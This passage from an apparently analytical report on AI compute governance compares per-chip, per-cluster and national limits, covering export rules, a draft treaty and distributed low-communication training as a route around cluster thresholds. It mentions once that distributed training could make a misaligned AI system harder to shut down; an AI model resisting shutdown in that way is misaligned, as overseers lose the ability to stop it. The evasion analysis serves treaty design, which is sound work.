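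The other way to stay under the limits is to make a large chip slow. The H20 is a downgraded H200 with an 814 mm² die. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia evidently designed it to stay below both. This approach uses much more silicon, because matching the arithmetic performance of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, each with a full-sized die. By contrast, two B30As would match a B300 with no more silicon than the B300 contains.

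So the density test counters the cheapest way of getting around a per-chip limit by using more chips. IFP puts the B30A's TPP at about 30,000, more than 18 times the 1,600 threshold for a chip this dense. A treaty that copied only the TPP figure, without the density test, would lose this protection.

### Huawei's 384-chip system

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. It connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, which IFP described in 2025 as China's best chip. The figures below compare it with Nvidia's NVL72 rack by multiplying IFP's per-chip numbers by the number of chips in each system. The NVL72 figures use the B300's speed in an eight-chip server, although Nvidia may run the chips somewhat faster in a rack.

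| Quantity | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | about 290 to 330 PFLOP/s | about 160 PFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,230 TB/s | about 580 TB/s |
| Power for the same arithmetic | 2.5 | 1 |

The range for Huawei's speed comes from two IFP reports that disagree. According to one, the H200 has 32% more processing power than the 910C, which implies about 290 PFLOP/s for the whole system. According to the other, the B30A would have 2.2 times the 910C's TPP, which implies about 330 PFLOP/s. Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's and is about twice as fast on either figure. Since it needs 2.5 times as much power for the same arithmetic, it would draw roughly four and a half to five times as much power in total.

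IFP argues that comparing the two systems is misleading because buyers can network any number of them together, and that what matters is performance per dollar and how many chips the manufacturer can produce. The B30A would have offered 2.9 times as much TPP per dollar as the 910C. IFP also says that Huawei's chips are less reliable and that their software is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

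Huawei's main constraint was production. IFP cited estimates that 5 to 20% of Huawei's Ascend chips were usable when they came off the production line, against 60 to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In October 2025 it projected that China would make enough HBM in 2026 for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would fill about 716 CloudMatrix systems. Buyers can get around a per-chip limit by buying more chips only if someone can make them. Export rules on chipmaking equipment therefore held Huawei back in a way that a cap on the 910C itself would not have.

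### Why links are harder to make up for

If a rule limits the links between chips instead, each additional chip adds less speed than the one before. Under the cube-root or fourth-root rule from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the cost of going faster rises quickly.

| Increase in training speed | Chips needed if arithmetic is the limit | Chips needed if link bandwidth is the limit |
|---|---|---|
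| 2 times | 2 times | 2.5 to 2.8 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 6.3 to 8 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 22 to 32 times |

Of the per-chip limits, a limit on the links between chips is the hardest to offset by spending more money. It also interferes least with small users, who run their models on a few chips and send little data between servers.

However, a mild limit on link speed does very little. In 2023 Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but an NVLink connection cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s to satisfy US rules at the time. According to IFP, Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months before the US stopped the sales. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in under two months. Halving the link speed didn't prevent a competitive training run, though the cluster was small compared with the largest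 American ones, and the effect of slower links should grow with cluster size.

The US has since stopped using link speed as a test for its most restricted chips. The October 2023 rule removed "interconnect bandwidth" from 3A090, according to the National Law Review. Link speed is still a test in 3A991, an entry for less sensitive chips. The text quoted by IFP covers any chip that can exchange 150 GB/s or more with other integrated circuits, counting all inputs and outputs in both directions. It excludes traffic to "volatile memories", since the HBM in an AI chip would otherwise exceed the threshold many times over.

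A treaty could adopt this definition with a lower number, but it would need two additions. First, the memory exception would have to be limited to memory that serves one chip, because two chips attached to the same memory could pass data through it. Second, the link limit would only work alongside a cap on arithmetic per package. Without one, manufacturers would have a strong reason to put more and more dies in one package, where the links between them would not count.

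### Fixed sets

A low link limit on every chip would also hurt companies that only want to run large models, which often need dozens of well-connected chips. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a "fixed set" to avoid this. Each chip could communicate at full speed with a predetermined group of other chips, but only slowly, or not at all, with chips outside it.

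Although the limit is built into each chip, it effectively caps the size of a cluster. A fixed set of 64 chip Bs has 7.7 TB of memory, enough for a model with more than three trillion weights at two bytes each. Its combined speed is 32 PFLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it would take about 250 years to do 10^26 FLOP. It can serve a very large model to customers but cannot train a frontier one, unless its owner finds a way to train across many sets with slow links between them.

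A fixed set must resist an owner with a strong motive to break it. Each chip must recognise the other members of its set and refuse fast connections to everything else, even if the owner rewrites its software. The set must also allow repairs. When one of the 64 chips fails, someone has to pair a replacement with the other 63, and anyone authorised to do this could also build a larger set.

The 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), by Petrie and colleagues, describe hardware that could do this. In Ansari's description, a second processor sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every instruction and data transfer going in or out. It could therefore enforce a fixed set, along with other rules such as a ceiling on total computation. Because this processor is programmable, a treaty body could in principle change the size of the set without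 replacing the chips.

All of the chip's traffic would pass through the second processor. Nobody has shown that this works at full speed, and Ansari notes that the published papers do not address how much it would slow the chip down. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but it is a single point of failure. Petrie's alternative, which spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors but leave each block physically exposed.

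Starting from existing chips would be cheaper. The H100 already has counters that track NVLink traffic and arithmetic, and the RAND researchers suggested that manufacturers could add logic to enforce a maximum. But Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined opponent.

In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip metering, which depends on the same kind of hardware, as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If they had started when the FlexHEG papers came out in mid-2025, the fixed set would be widespread between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2033. Chips sold before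 then would have no such restriction.

### How strong is the case for chip limits?

Limits on each chip are mostly clear. A manufacturer knows a chip's specifications before making it, and an official can classify a design once instead of investigating every data centre. But people can still dispute how to measure a chip's performance. IFP calls the B30A more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, based on TPP. The B30A's TPP of 30,000 reflects its speed on 4-bit numbers, which the H20 cannot use for arithmetic. On 8-bit numbers, the B30A would be about 7.6 times as fast. Which figure is more accurate depends on whether developers learn to train with 4-bit arithmetic, and rule-makers have to choose between them before they know whether that will happen.

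Chip limits also apply at the point of sale, when there are few sellers and the goods are easy to identify. The United States has moved the check earlier, to the factory. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips fall under export-control category 3A090.a unless the designer or the chip meets set conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in countries that need a licence for such chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Because a handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, this presumption covers most of the market.

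A limit on each chip does little after the chip is sold. Ansari notes that current export controls cannot verify who uses a chip, detect its diversion through a third country or stop buyers from combining weaker chips. IFP cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Smuggling would matter less under a treaty that applied the same cap everywhere, because no factory would make chips above the cap. The United States restricts who may buy powerful chips but lets American companies buy as many as they like. A universal cap would also end production of H100s and Blackwell chips, which the United States depends on more than any other country.

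The last argument is that a chip limit makes every unit of computing more expensive. In the B30A estimate, the increase is 24% when a chip is simply cut in half, which IFP thinks Chinese state subsidies could easily cover. A company planning to spend billions on a cluster would see it as a nuisance. A cap as tight as the H20's raises the server price per unit of arithmetic more than fourfold, which is a serious obstacle to training but leaves inference cheaper than before.

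A per-chip limit has a stronger effect when factories are the bottleneck. If a density limit forced all manufacturers to make chips like the H20, the same number of full-sized dies would deliver only 15% as much arithmetic as H100s. World computing power would grow much more slowly until manufacturers built new factories, which takes years. This is consistent with a statement by DeepSeek's chief executive that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. A per-chip limit will probably work while the permitted chips are scarce and weaken as production catches up.

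### Which substitutions remain

The ways around a chip limit depend on which quantity it covers.

| Limit on each chip | How a builder can make up for it |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | Buy more chips, choose chips with more memory for inference, or train for longer |
| Memory capacity | Split the model across chips, or add ordinary server memory where speed matters less |
| Memory bandwidth | Buy more chips, store the weights as shorter numbers, or serve more users at once |
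| Power | Buy more chips, or wait for more efficient ones |
| Link speed | Put more dies in a package, or use training methods that exchange data less often |

A limit on power is probably the weakest per-chip limit. IFP estimates that the B30A cluster uses about 20% less energy than the B300 cluster with the same performance, so splitting the hardware into smaller chips might save electricity.

Joint limits on each chip, such as 0.5 PFLOP/s, 120 GB and 4 TB/s, would stop manufacturers from making up for slower arithmetic with more or faster memory. But 40,000 chips at those limits would still match the arithmetic speed of 10,000 of chip A, with four times the memory bandwidth and three times the memory capacity. If the links were fast enough for 40% utilisation, the cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days.

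Rules for larger units can have the same gap if they rely on the chip definition. The US remote-access rule covers only chips in 3A090 and 4A090 and related items, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A company could fill a data centre with chips just below the 3A090 thresholds and rent all of them to a Chinese developer without a licence under that rule. At a TPP of 2,368 each, 5,068 chips would exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million, but the rule would still not apply.

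## What happens when the limits apply to each cluster?

A limit on each cluster applies to the combined performance of its chips, so a builder gains nothing by replacing one fast chip with four slow ones. If a treaty allowed 20 EFLOP/s per cluster, either 10,000 of chip A or 40,000 of chip B would reach the limit. But the treaty would have to define which chips belong to the same cluster, and builders could arrange their chips to suit the definition. A developer could also train for longer on a permitted cluster, or spread one training run over several of them.

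### How existing texts define a cluster

Executive Order 14110 covered a cluster only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and it met thresholds for speed (10^20 operations per second for training AI) and networking (100 gigabits per second), according to the order's text on GovInfo. The machines had to be "transitively connected", so two machines without a direct link still belonged to the same cluster if a chain of fast links ran between them. The order did not cap a cluster's size, but anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a covered cluster had to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it contained.

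In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent version of this duty. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) kept the 10^20 threshold but changed the other two tests. It raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to share a data centre. Two campuses joined by a 400-gigabit line would have counted as one cluster, while a data centre with a 200-gigabit network would no longer have been covered. Companies would have had to report every quarter, including their plans for the next six months, and answer BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

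The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order, and the proposal never took effect. The proposal's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). BIS had already collected some information under the order through a mandatory survey of developers that it issued in January 2024.

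Neither text specifies how many bits the numbers must have, so the same threshold can mean very different amounts of hardware. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s if the operations are 16-bit, and about 50,500 H100s or 22,000 B300s if they are 8-bit. With 4-bit operations, about 7,400 B300s would be enough, although a lawyer could argue that 4-bit speed doesn't count as capacity "for training AI" while developers can't train with it. The BIS proposal did settle two smaller points. It left out the assumption about zeros that lets Nvidia advertise a figure twice as high, and it counted each multiply-and-add step as two operations.

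A US export rule from October 2022 instead uses physical volume to set the boundary of a cluster. It requires a licence to export certain chips and computers if the exporter knows they are for a "supercomputer" in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100 PFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers or 200 PFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet, which is about 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high. An H100 performs about 67 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so roughly 3,000 of them reach the 32-bit threshold.

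An official can check a volume with a tape measure, and spreading the chips out does little to evade the limit. With one eight-chip server on every 16 square feet of floor, the space would still hold 400 servers, or 3,200 H100s. The choice of number format is a bigger weakness. AI training mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so a manufacturer could leave out most of the circuits for longer numbers and sell a chip that trains models well but hardly counts towards the threshold.

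*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, has the broadest definition of the four. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. The bandwidth limit is 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Any chips that someone could set up to train or run AI count towards the total, because in the paper's view there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. The treaty allows clusters above the threshold, but their owners must keep them in declared facilities and accept monitoring.

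| Text | Threshold | What makes chips one cluster | What the owner or seller must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer rule (2022) | 100 PFLOP/s (64-bit) or 200 PFLOP/s (32-bit) | A space of 41,600 cubic feet | Get an export licence |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^20 operations per second | One data centre and links above 100 Gbit/s | Report it |
| BIS proposal (2024) | 10^20 operations per second | Links above 300 Gbit/s | Report it every quarter |
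| Draft treaty (2025) | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | One place, links above 25 Gbit/s, or shared work | Declare it and accept monitoring |

As chips improve, fewer of them are needed to reach the treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and filled two servers, and the drafters argue that very few individuals own that many. But a single server with eight B300 chips performs about 18 PFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which makes it 18 H100-equivalents. It counts as about 30 by TPP, which the treaty also uses to define an H100-equivalent. A university that bought one of these servers would have to place it under international monitoring.

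### Where one cluster ends

Suppose a company has two halls on one campus, each with 60,000 H100s, and a single 400-gigabit line between them. Each hall can perform 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so they exceed 10^20 only if they are counted together. Under the executive order, the company would have had to report them only if the two halls were a "single datacenter", and it would probably have argued that they were not. Under the BIS proposal, the 400-gigabit line would have made them one cluster, but a 200-gigabit line would not have.

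In engineering terms, the line barely connects the halls. Each of the 60,000 chips in a hall gets less than 7 megabits per second of the line's bandwidth, while its connection to other servers in the same hall runs at 400 gigabits per second. A fixed threshold for link speed therefore treats a line between two huge halls, with little bandwidth per chip, the same as a fast connection between two servers. Measuring bandwidth per chip would describe ordinary training better, but it would exclude the slow links that low-communication training can use. A rule-maker who worries about such training therefore has a reason to keep the cruder fixed threshold.

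Under the draft treaty, the question doesn't arise for sites of this size, because each hall is thousands of times over the threshold. With a threshold this low, the boundary of a cluster matters mainly for small sites. Four H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster, but two in one city and two in another are covered only if the pairs have fast links or work together. The treaty lets people keep unregistered sets of chips if they don't combine them, move them between sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training. Training one model across several small sites is therefore already illegal under the draft, but proving that sites work together is much harder than proving where the chips are. The "linked data centers" provision in the US remote-access rule depends on the same kind of fact.

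### Training for longer

Some proposals limit a model's total training computation as well as the speed of the hardware. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes ceilings of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also limits both. The next table shows why a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would be a weak barrier on its own. It assumes the hardware runs at full speed on 16-bit numbers.

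| Cluster at the threshold | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| US supercomputer rule (about 3,000 H100s) | 4 days | 11 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 3 hours | 116 days |

At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the cluster in the last row would take about 290 days to reach Aguirre's training ceiling. The cluster limit would only delay a developer who ignored that ceiling.

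The draft treaty sets its hardware threshold low enough to enforce its training ban. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. According to the treaty's notes, 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The times are the same for 16-bit numbers at full utilisation, since the H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The treaty counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer can't double its allowance by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

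The hardware threshold does less to protect the draft's third ceiling, which limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23 FLOP. The draft includes this ceiling because many powerful models are already public and anyone can improve them with further training. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so an owner could break this rule within a few months on a legal, unregistered cluster.

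Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. By then it would cover much ordinary office and consumer hardware. The draft gives this as a reason to restrict research on algorithms too, which is the most controversial part of the plan. It also allows the threshold to be lowered, for example to 8 H100-equivalents.

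#### How long would a developer wait?

In theory a developer can make up for any speed limit by waiting, but a very long run stops making sense when hardware, software and budgets improve in the meantime. Someone who starts later with better tools will overtake it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty was also written, uses a formula for this that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022:

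longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_investment).

Each g is a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. To derive the formula, suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a certain date and starts training T years before it, with the equipment, software and budget of the starting day. The useful training done by that date is proportional to T × e^(−gT), where g is the sum of the three rates. Starting earlier increases the first factor and shrinks the second, and the product is largest when T = 1/g.

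Rahman's figures for the current, unregulated industry are annual growth factors of 1.37 for the arithmetic a dollar buys, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending on frontier training. The equivalent continuous rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67, so the longest sensible run is 1/2.67 = 0.375 years, or about four and a half months. Under a strict treaty, Rahman assumes the three grow by 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which raises the longest sensible run to 740 days. In that time, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents can do about 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on training.

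Once a developer's cluster reaches a speed cap, cheaper chips and bigger budgets no longer make it faster, so only the software term remains in the calculation of the longest sensible run. With software still improving threefold a year, that run is 1 ÷ 1.10 years, or about 11 months. A cluster held to 10^20 FLOP/s would do a little over 10^27 FLOP in that time at 40% utilisation. A speed cap therefore limits the size of a training run, but at roughly two and a half times what a developer would do with the same cluster today.

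That is a rough guide, because a developer can adopt better software during a run or continue training an older model. A government might also accept a three-year run if it had no other way to get the model.

### Training across several sites

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the weights, so all copies stay identical. Low-communication training lets the copies differ for a while. In an early version, which Sebastian Stich analysed in 2019, each group trains its copy for many steps before the groups average their weights. If they average once every 100 steps, they send a hundredth of the data.

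In the example of the 200 GB model, chips on a 10-gigabit line spent only 6% of their time computing. If they exchange results once every 100 steps instead, that share rises to 86%, the same as with a line 100 times faster.

In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), introduced by Arthur Douillard and colleagues in 2023, each copy of the model trains alone for a number of steps, then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. The average of those changes is applied to the shared model as one large step. A 2025 version sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working, so the chips lose no computing time as long as each transfer finishes before the next one is due.

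Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, lets the copies run at different speeds. According to Rahman, each copy runs independently, and the system combines their updates once enough have arrived. It gives more weight to updates from copies that have processed more text. One run can therefore use different types of chip and continue when some chips fail.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to spread training across several sites. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A local grid may also be unable to supply enough electricity for one very large site. Sevilla and Troynikov of Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that developers could synchronise several frontier-scale data centres. Their example used 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable to connect 23 data centres drawing 10 GW in total. If companies build networks like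 that, regulators will also face the boundary problem with the largest and most visible developers, who may not be trying to avoid a rule.

Kryś and colleagues (2025), who studied what this kind of training means for governance, distinguished distributed training, in which one developer uses several sites, from decentralised training, in which independent parties pool their hardware. Rahman lists the risks they identified as the spread of dangerous capabilities, less oversight, and greater difficulty in shutting down a misaligned or misused system. The last risk is a direct problem for cluster rules, because closing one site may not stop the run.

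#### How far it has got

In the largest published run of the DiLoCo type, a group of participants trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, over the internet in 2026. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just under half the draft treaty's limit, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and about a five-thousandth of the 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP that the growth trend implies for the largest runs in late 2026.

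Covenant-72B shows that the method works outside a laboratory. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the model matched Llama-2-70B after training on substantially less text. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so matching it three years later is weak evidence that low-communication training can produce a frontier model.

#### What gets lost

Chips that exchange data rarely can be busy all the time and still waste much of their work. Rahman estimates the useful share by multiplying several factors:

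useful share = (loss from rare exchanges) × (loss from compression) × (loss from averaging),

where each factor is the fraction that remains after the loss.

When copies exchange updates rarely, each works from outdated information about the others, which causes a loss of about 2 to 10% in the runs Rahman modelled. Compressing the updates makes them slightly inaccurate, but developers can carry the error forward and correct it in the next update, and the loss is only about 1%. Averaging the copies causes a much larger loss. Training is like walking downhill in search of the lowest point, and if two copies have gone down neighbouring valleys, their average position may be on the ridge between them. This loss grows with the number of copies and is smaller for larger models. Rahman estimates that between 15% and 90% remains after averaging.

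Multiplying the low ends of the three factors, and then the high ends, gives a useful share of roughly 13 to 87%. At the low end, a developer would need more than seven times as much arithmetic as in a single cluster. If the developer has to split the model between sites because it is too big for one, a fourth factor reduces the share further.

Training across small sites also loses efficiency because each site can hold only a small model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given amount of training computation has a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of text, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Adding more sites means training the small model far past that balance, so each extra FLOP improves it less. Rahman counts this as a separate penalty but thinks the penalty is too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose to overtrain a small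 model that will be cheaper to run.

#### How much to trust the extrapolation

Rahman concludes that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed the training thresholds in the draft treaty, the EU AI Act and SB 53 using sites that each stay below the treaty's hardware threshold, but that the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run.

This result comes from a simulation. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments on models of at most 16 billion weights with at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The runs Rahman considers feasible use around a hundred times as much computation as Covenant-72B. In the case most sensitive to the assumptions, where the developer divides the model between sites, replacing the best guesses with conservative values cut the useful computation by about half. Rahman regards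 the basic finding as robust but the precise figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain.

Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the developer. The developer is assumed to have as much good training text as it wants, which at the upper end means tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. It is also assumed to keep a secret project running for up to two years, with all copies finishing their work at the same moment. A six-month project would still exceed the thresholds, though the resulting model would be weaker.

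Other assumptions are pessimistic about what the developer can do. Rahman generally assumed that performance gets worse beyond the tested range. Covenant-72B, which appeared after he built the first version of the simulator, did better on compression than he had assumed. The methods are also improving, and Google is among the companies working on them.

There is strong evidence that low-communication training works at around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It is plausible at 10^25 FLOP, but there is little evidence for it above 10^26. A treaty that limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP is close enough to the published results that its drafters can't treat training split across small sites as hypothetical. Such training is a much smaller concern at present for a rule meant to stop runs of 10^27 FLOP, though large companies could still reach that scale by linking their own data centres.

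### A second trigger on memory

When sites rarely exchange data, each one normally needs a complete copy of the model, so extra sites add arithmetic but don't make room for a larger model. The memory at each site therefore determines the size of the model, which in turn determines how much of the computation is wasted. A threshold that counts only arithmetic gives builders a reason to choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, as Chinese companies did with the H20 under the US limits on each chip.

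Rahman proposes to close this gap with a second trigger at 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, counted only operations per second in the version Rahman examined, but it now includes the same memory figure. According to its notes, this part of the definition is meant to hinder training across many small sites, and memory is less important than operations per second for other purposes.

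With the trigger in place, a developer using unregistered sites would have to train a model less than half as large, or split a larger one between sites and accept the extra losses. Rahman estimates that the developer would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about 50% more. Both estimates come from the same simulation and share its uncertainties.

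A 50% cost increase is about what IFP expected a Chinese developer to face if it built a training cluster from H200s instead of B300s. That would discourage a company with a legal alternative, but a state that had already decided to break a treaty would probably pay it. Rahman says the trigger makes evasion expensive and complicated but not impossible. The larger number of sites may matter more than the money, because each site needs equipment and staff, and someone may notice or report it.

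According to Rahman, the trigger places little burden on lawful users. Workstations with four to eight graphics chips stay below the 1,280 GB threshold, an H100 server holds 640 GB, and companies that render films use chips with a different kind of memory. But by calculation, a single B300 server already exceeds the threshold. The treaty uses the term "accelerator memory", and a definition that covered only HBM would leave out high-bandwidth flash. That omission matters less for training, because rewriting the weights at every step would wear the flash out.

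### The two invented chips under a site limit

Suppose a treaty treats every site as a separate cluster and allows each one 2 EFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic and 240 TB of memory. A site with 1,000 of chip A reaches the arithmetic limit with 160 TB of memory. The arithmetic limit would allow 4,000 of chip B, but 2,000 already hold 240 TB, so the memory limit restricts the site to half the permitted speed. The last column shows the result for chip B if the treaty limited only arithmetic.

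| Per site | Chip A | Chip B | Chip B, no memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Speed | 2 EFLOP/s | 1 EFLOP/s | 2 EFLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 160 TB | 240 TB | 480 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 PB/s | 8 PB/s | 16 PB/s |
| Power | 1 MW | 1 MW | 2 MW |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Sites needed for 20 EFLOP/s | 10 | 20 | 10 |

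If each site has to train alone, the limit is severe. A single cluster of 20 EFLOP/s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days, while a site with chip A would need four years. The chip A site would reach about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the 11 months that a developer might sensibly wait under a speed cap.

The run finishes much sooner if the sites can work together. If low-communication training wastes half of the arithmetic, which is near the middle of Rahman's range, ten sites with chip A would finish in about 290 days, twice as long as the single cluster. The same limit therefore makes the run take either ten times or twice as long, depending on whether the treaty forbids sites to cooperate and the ban can be enforced. With chip B the developer needs 20 sites, and training with more copies of the model usually wastes more arithmetic.

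A builder can also combine the two chips. A site with 750 of chip A and 1,000 of chip B reaches both of the treaty's limits exactly, with 2 EFLOP/s and 240 TB of memory, and draws 1.25 MW. Its memory bandwidth is 7 PB/s, compared with 4 PB/s for a site that uses only chip A, so it is much better at generating text.

The 240 TB memory limit in this example is almost 190 times as high as the treaty's trigger, and any current model would fit within it many times over. It restricts the number of chip Bs at a site but does not force the developer to train a smaller model. To get the effect Rahman describes, a rule-maker would have to set the limit low enough to determine the size of the model, which would also prevent companies from running large models on sites of that size.

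The site limit as it stands would barely affect companies that only serve users. Conversations don't depend on each other, so a company can divide its customers among 20 sites without losing speed. Twenty sites with chip B have the same 4.8 PB of memory and 160 PB/s of memory bandwidth as the 40,000-chip cluster that a limit on each chip would permit. The site limit would also have little effect on the parts of training in which a model generates attempts at problems and the developer keeps the good ones, because the sites can work separately and send back little more than text. Rahman considers fine-tuning and this kind of reinforcement learning easier to spread across sites than the first, largest phase of training. As developers put more of their computation into these later phases, a limit on each site will slow them down less.

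A site limit also does not prevent a company from building more sites. Ten sites with chip A can do as much arithmetic as the cluster that the treaty ruled out, and a hundred can do ten times as much, with chips that draw 100 MW in total.

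## What happens when the limits apply to a country's total?

A limit on a country's total covers every AI chip the country holds, at all its sites. As with a limit on each cluster, the country gains nothing by replacing a fast chip with slower ones. It also gains nothing by opening another site, because the chips there count towards the same total. The naval treaties of the 1920s similarly capped the tonnage of whole fleets.

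Suppose a treaty limits a country to 20 EFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, 3.6 PB of memory and 15 MW of power for its AI chips. If the country buys only chip A, it can buy 10,000 chips before reaching the arithmetic limit, although the memory limit would allow 22,500 and the power limit 15,000. If it buys only chip B, it reaches both the memory and power limits at 30,000 chips, which provide only 15 EFLOP/s.

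The country does better by mixing the two chips. With 5,000 of chip A and 20,000 of chip B, it reaches both the arithmetic and power limits exactly. The last row of the table uses the earlier inference example with a 100 GB model.

| National holding | 10,000 of chip A | 30,000 of chip B | 5,000 of A and 20,000 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 EFLOP/s | 15 EFLOP/s | 20 EFLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 1.6 PB | 3.6 PB | 3.2 PB |
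| Power | 10 MW | 15 MW | 15 MW |
| Memory bandwidth (no limit) | 40 PB/s | 120 PB/s | 100 PB/s |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | 145 days | 193 days | 145 days |
| Tokens per second | 30 million | 40 million | 42 million |

The mixed fleet serves more text than either of the others, and it trains as fast as the chip A fleet if one network can keep both kinds of chip busy. A rule-maker who tests a joint national limit against one chip design at a time will underestimate what the limit permits.

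A limit on a country's total also makes training compete with everyday use. Under a limit on each chip or site, a company can buy more permitted hardware to train a model without turning customers away. Under the country limit, the 145-day run uses every chip in the country, and it would take 290 days if half of them kept serving customers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to limiting national totals. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China could expect to be refused. Every other country got an allocation, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff's memo *The Parting Blow* puts at 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. Officials would normally approve licences up to that amount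 and refuse them afterwards.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, converts the allocation to 49,901 H100s, worth roughly $1.25 billion. Every country in the middle group got the same allocation, so India's was no larger than Yemen's.

The allocation was not a true ceiling, because chips could enter a country by other routes:

- A buyer could order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, only notifying the government, and these did not count towards the allocation. Taken literally, thirty such buyers could have doubled a country's holdings.
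- A company from a middle-group country could apply for an authorisation of its own if it met strict security conditions. Its ceiling would have risen from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027, more than six times the national allocation.
- An American company with a general authorisation could build abroad if it kept at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States and 75% in the United States and the allied group together. It could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 7% is 70,000.
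- A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its quota, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

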